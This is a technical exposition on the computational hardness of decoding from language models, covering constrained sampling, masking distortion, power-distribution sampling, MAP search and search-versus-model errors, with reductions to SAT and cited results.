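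Requiring a fixed number of syllables is just as hard, and so is requiring a rhyme. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) notes that even the probability that a text ends in "love" is intractable. If we change Pachet and Roy's model so that it writes "love" after a satisfying setting and "hate" after a failing one, the probability of ending in "love" is again the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so computing it requires counting the solutions.

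Filling a gap in a text is hard because the filling must fit the words that come after it. A program can try all 50,000 tokens in a one-token gap and score each completed text, but a ten-token gap has about 10⁴⁷ possible fillings. Pachet and Roy point out that fixing the length of a text is a special case in which only the end-of-sequence token follows the gap.

A program might avoid computing h by producing acceptable texts in another order. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of a number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can choose the primes first, multiply them, and print the product before the primes. A left-to-right model that remembers only what it has written must print the product and then factor it, which no known classical algorithm does efficiently for large numbers.

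Changing the order doesn't help with Pachet and Roy's model. Every text of the required length is a solution to the formula, so drawing a single sample would solve it. Approximate counting doesn't help either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) restates a classical result that, for a broad class of problems including SAT, a fast method for approximately counting solutions gives a fast method for sampling them almost uniformly, and vice versa.

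### How masking distorts the probabilities

Systems that must produce valid code or database queries often use masking. At each step, the program removes every token that cannot lead to valid text and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This guarantees validity, but it ignores differences in h among the tokens that remain.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five random bits and the valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. All 17 are equally probable under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first bit is 0 half the time, and every later bit must then be 0. So 00000 has a probability of 1/2, and each of the others has 1/32.

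*AdapTrack* (2025) gives a general formula for this distortion. Masking divides a text's original probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. For 00000, that total is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the next four, so masking multiplies its probability by 16. The other strings get no increase. Masking thus favours texts with steps where the model gave most of its probability to forbidden tokens, which may be why masked output can read unnaturally.

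The distortion can often be reduced with little extra computation. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate h from the candidate token and from information that the masking program already keeps about its position in the grammar. They trained it on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, each labelled valid or invalid. Averaged over the grammars they tested, their method's KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times smaller than masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long.

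### Why training cannot always solve the problem

Another option is to train a new model whose ordinary samples already follow the conditioned distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P and NP differ, there are models and quickly checkable requirements for which no autoregressive model with polynomial-time next-token probabilities has exactly that distribution.

The proof uses a model that can write any formula followed by any setting of its variables, and conditions it on the setting satisfying the formula. Only formulas with a solution can then appear. If an efficient autoregressive model had this conditioned distribution, someone could multiply its next-token probabilities for the formula alone, and the result would be above zero exactly when the formula had a solution. This would solve SAT in polynomial time.

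The theorem on MAP decoding uses a different model for each formula. Here, one model and one requirement are enough, because the formula is part of the text. A softmax model also fails for the simpler reason that it never gives an invalid token a probability of exactly zero. But the argument about SAT doesn't depend on that, so it also applies to models with output functions that allow zeros, such as entmax.

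The theorem rules out an exact match but does not rule out a good approximation. Rejection sampling, which draws texts until one meets the requirement, does match the conditioned distribution exactly, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that nothing limits how many draws it needs. When Kim and colleagues required 30-token texts from Google's Gemma-2B to contain "amazing", only about one in 435 did.

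They then trained a second model to approximate the conditioned distribution and rejected its failures. This raised the share of acceptable texts to 41.6%. They also show that

KL(ideal, trained) = KL(ideal, output) − log(acceptance rate),

where "output" is the distribution that remains after rejection. Neither term on the right can be negative, so training the model closer to the ideal limits both the remaining distortion and the number of wasted draws.

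Simpler methods distorted the texts much more. Prompting Gemma to include "amazing" produced many acceptable texts, but the word usually came early and the texts were less varied. Adding "amazing" as the last token when the text did not already contain it gave a KL divergence of 6.06, compared with 0.633 for the trained model with rejection.

### Requirements that stay easy

A required beginning causes no difficulty, because the program can start from it and let the model continue. Pachet and Roy explain that a requirement on the whole text is also manageable when a short summary of the text so far determines h. For a Markov model, the summary must include the last token, which determines the probabilities of what follows. It must also track whether the requirement can still be met, and a finite automaton can often do this. A finite automaton is a machine that reads one token at a time and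 stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number.

The same method works for hidden Markov models. With 100 hidden states, an automaton with 20 states and a text of 30 tokens, a program computes only about 60,000 values of h, working backwards from the end. Conditioning is therefore easy for these models, although Goodman proved that finding their most probable string is NP-hard. Conditioning only requires adding up the probabilities of all the paths, while finding the mode requires comparing the totals for individual strings.

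*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains a hidden Markov model to imitate a language model and uses its estimate of h to adjust the language model's choices. The method allows nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths for the same text and can describe many requirements compactly. An equivalent ordinary automaton may need exponentially many states, and exactly counting the texts a nondeterministic automaton accepts is #P-complete even without a language model. But a randomised algorithm can estimate the count to any chosen relative accuracy in polynomial time, and Sun and Meel extend it to the probabilities of a hidden Markov model. Their guarantee doesn't cover the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model it imitates.

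Some requirements are hard whatever the language model is like. Ahmed and colleagues point out that if a neural network judges whether a text is toxic, the calculation is intractable even if that network is a single artificial neuron. It remains intractable even if the tokens are independent of each other, which would make the question about "love" trivial.

### Sampling from the power distribution

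People want samples from the power distribution because sharpening has improved models' answers to mathematics problems, so the objection that the mode is often useless is weaker here. Ji and colleagues and Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu attribute the difficulty of sampling from it to sums over all possible completions, which also make conditioning difficult. But such sums are easy to compute for hidden Markov models, so needing them doesn't prove that sampling is hard.

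The following proof, which is not from the papers on power sampling, works for any fixed exponent α above 1. It uses the padded version of Pachet and Roy's model, which writes m random bits, stops if they satisfy the formula, and otherwise writes k more random bits.

A satisfying text has a probability of 2⁻ᵐ. Raising this to the power α gives it a weight of w = 2⁻ᵅᵐ before rescaling. Each failing setting leads to 2ᵏ texts with a probability of 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺ᵏ⁾ each, so their combined weight is

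2ᵏ × 2⁻ᵅ⁽ᵐ⁺ᵏ⁾ = w × 2⁻ᵏ⁽ᵅ⁻¹⁾.

There are at most 2ᵐ failing settings. If k is large enough that k(α − 1) ≥ m + 1, all the failing texts together weigh at most

2ᵐ × w × 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ = w/2.

If the formula has even one solution, the satisfying texts have total weight at least w. A sample from the power distribution is then a solution with probability at least w/(w + w/2) = 2/3.

For the three-variable formula with α = 2 and k = 4, the chance of getting a solution rises from 25% to 84%. For a formula with 100 variables and one solution, an ordinary sample finds the solution with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With α = 4 and 34 bits of padding, a sample from the power distribution finds it at least two thirds of the time. Weaker sharpening needs more padding, such as 1,010 bits when α = 1.1, but for any fixed α the padding grows only linearly with the number of variables.

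A fast sampler would therefore give a fast randomised test for SAT. The test builds the model, draws one sample, and checks whether the sample's first m bits satisfy the formula. It never answers "yes" if the formula has no solution, and it answers "yes" at least two thirds of the time if there is one. Repeating the test 20 times reduces the chance of missing a solution to less than one in three billion.

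Problems with this kind of test form the class RP, for randomised polynomial time. The test must never give a false "yes", and when the correct answer is "yes", it must give that answer at least half the time. Since every problem in NP reduces to SAT, a fast sampler for the power distribution would put all of NP inside RP. Most complexity theorists consider this about as unlikely as P equalling NP.

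Allowing some error doesn't make the problem easy. If k(α − 1) is at least m + 10, solutions have more than 99.9% of the probability whenever one exists. A sampler whose probability for every set of texts is off by at most 0.9 would then still return a solution nearly one time in ten, so running it repeatedly would solve SAT.

Ordinary low-temperature sampling stays fast on this model because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time, not over whole texts. Every uncertain token is a random bit with two equally probable values, so lowering the temperature doesn't change the probabilities.

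A proof that a power sampler is fast must therefore assume something about the language model. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's proof assumes that all lines of reasoning are about equally probable. The hardness result doesn't explain why the samplers in Talwar and colleagues' tests failed to converge, since a model's solutions to a mathematics problem may be nothing like the construction in the hardness proof.

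### Telling a search error from a model error

A poor output may come from a search error or from a model error, in which the model gives a worse text a higher probability than a better one. *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) suggests trying a better search algorithm if search errors are common and working on the model if they are rare.

Comparing the decoder's output with a human translation sometimes shows whether the search or the model is at fault. If the human translation is more probable under the model, the decoder has made a search error. If the human translation is better but less probable, the model has made an error. *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* uses a broader version of this test, in which one system's model ranks another system's list of best translations. If the translations it ranks first are better than those its own search found,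 the search is probably at fault.

These comparisons cover only the texts that someone has thought to include. A text more probable than the decoder's output is a short proof that the decoder missed the mode, but no known method gives a short proof, for every model, that no such text exists. Without exact search, a developer usually can't tell which output scores highest under the objective.

In translation, this uncertainty hid a serious flaw. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains that search seemed more likely to be at fault, because beam search was very simple compared with the search methods of some earlier systems. When Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search, they found that more than half of the modes were empty, and concluded that the system needed "just the right amount of beam search errors". Researchers could have found the problem earlier without exact search, since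 computing the probability of an empty translation takes only one step, but they would have had to think of checking it.

A decoder that works well because of its search errors may stop working when the search improves. Stahlberg and Byrne note that length normalisation and word rewards often suit only one beam width, so developers have to retune them when they change it. Power sampling may have a similar problem, since the collapse into very short answers appeared only when Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match the target more closely. If exact search never finishes on newer models, flaws like these will be harder to find.

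### Changing the objective

If the mode is bad, a developer can look for a better objective. For example, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable text of a given length, which was usually better than the ordinary mode. But the output that maximizes a better objective isn't necessarily easier to find.

Finding the most probable text is still NP-hard when the user fixes its length or number of syllables. Pachet and Roy prove that it is also NP-hard when only certain tokens may appear at each position.

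Other objectives run into similar limits. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) studies a loss that compares texts by their runs of N tokens. It proves that a decoder that has access only to next-token probabilities and is optimal for every distribution needs time exponential in the length of the text.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) studies programs that can also query an approximate reward model about partial texts. For texts of T tokens with B choices at each step, the paper constructs hard cases in which Q queries succeed with a probability of at most Q/B²ᵀᐟ³. With two choices and 150 tokens, a trillion queries would succeed with a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. Neither result requires P and NP to differ, but both apply only to programs that can't look inside the model.

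A better objective can make the best output more useful, but no objective can guarantee that a fast program will find that output on every task. If a prompt contains a logical formula and asks for a solution, any fast method that always answered correctly would solve SAT, whatever the model's probabilities are and however the decoder uses them.

### What to expect on ordinary prompts

Ordinary prompts may look nothing like the worst cases in these theorems. The proofs construct those cases from logical formulas or by hiding the target among exponentially many texts. SAT is NP-hard too, yet modern programs routinely solve large formulas from industrial problems.

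The compute needed for exact conditioning depends on how often the model meets the requirement without it. If 90% of a model's outputs are valid, rejection sampling needs only 1.1 draws on average. If one in 435 is valid, it needs 435 draws on average, which is still possible for short texts. With 50 independent requirements, each of which the model meets half the time, it would need about 10¹⁵ draws, so a developer would have to use one of the approximations.

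Finding the mode is also easy for some tasks, such as grammar correction. Stahlberg and colleagues compared tasks and sentences by the total probability of the 100 most probable outputs. This total tended to be smaller when people's corrections or translations of a sentence differed more, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.51 on two grammar test sets and −0.53 for English–German translation.

Even when beam search misses the mode, it may find outputs that together are nearly as probable as the most probable ones. In every test except Finnish–English translation, the total probability of the 100 outputs from beam search was within 0.001 of the highest possible total. This is good evidence that beam search comes close in grammar correction, where a few outputs have most of the probability. It is weaker evidence for translation, where the mode itself may have a probability below 0.001.

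A task with a single right answer is easy only if the model gives that answer a high probability. The grammar model often does, but a model that writes random bits does not.
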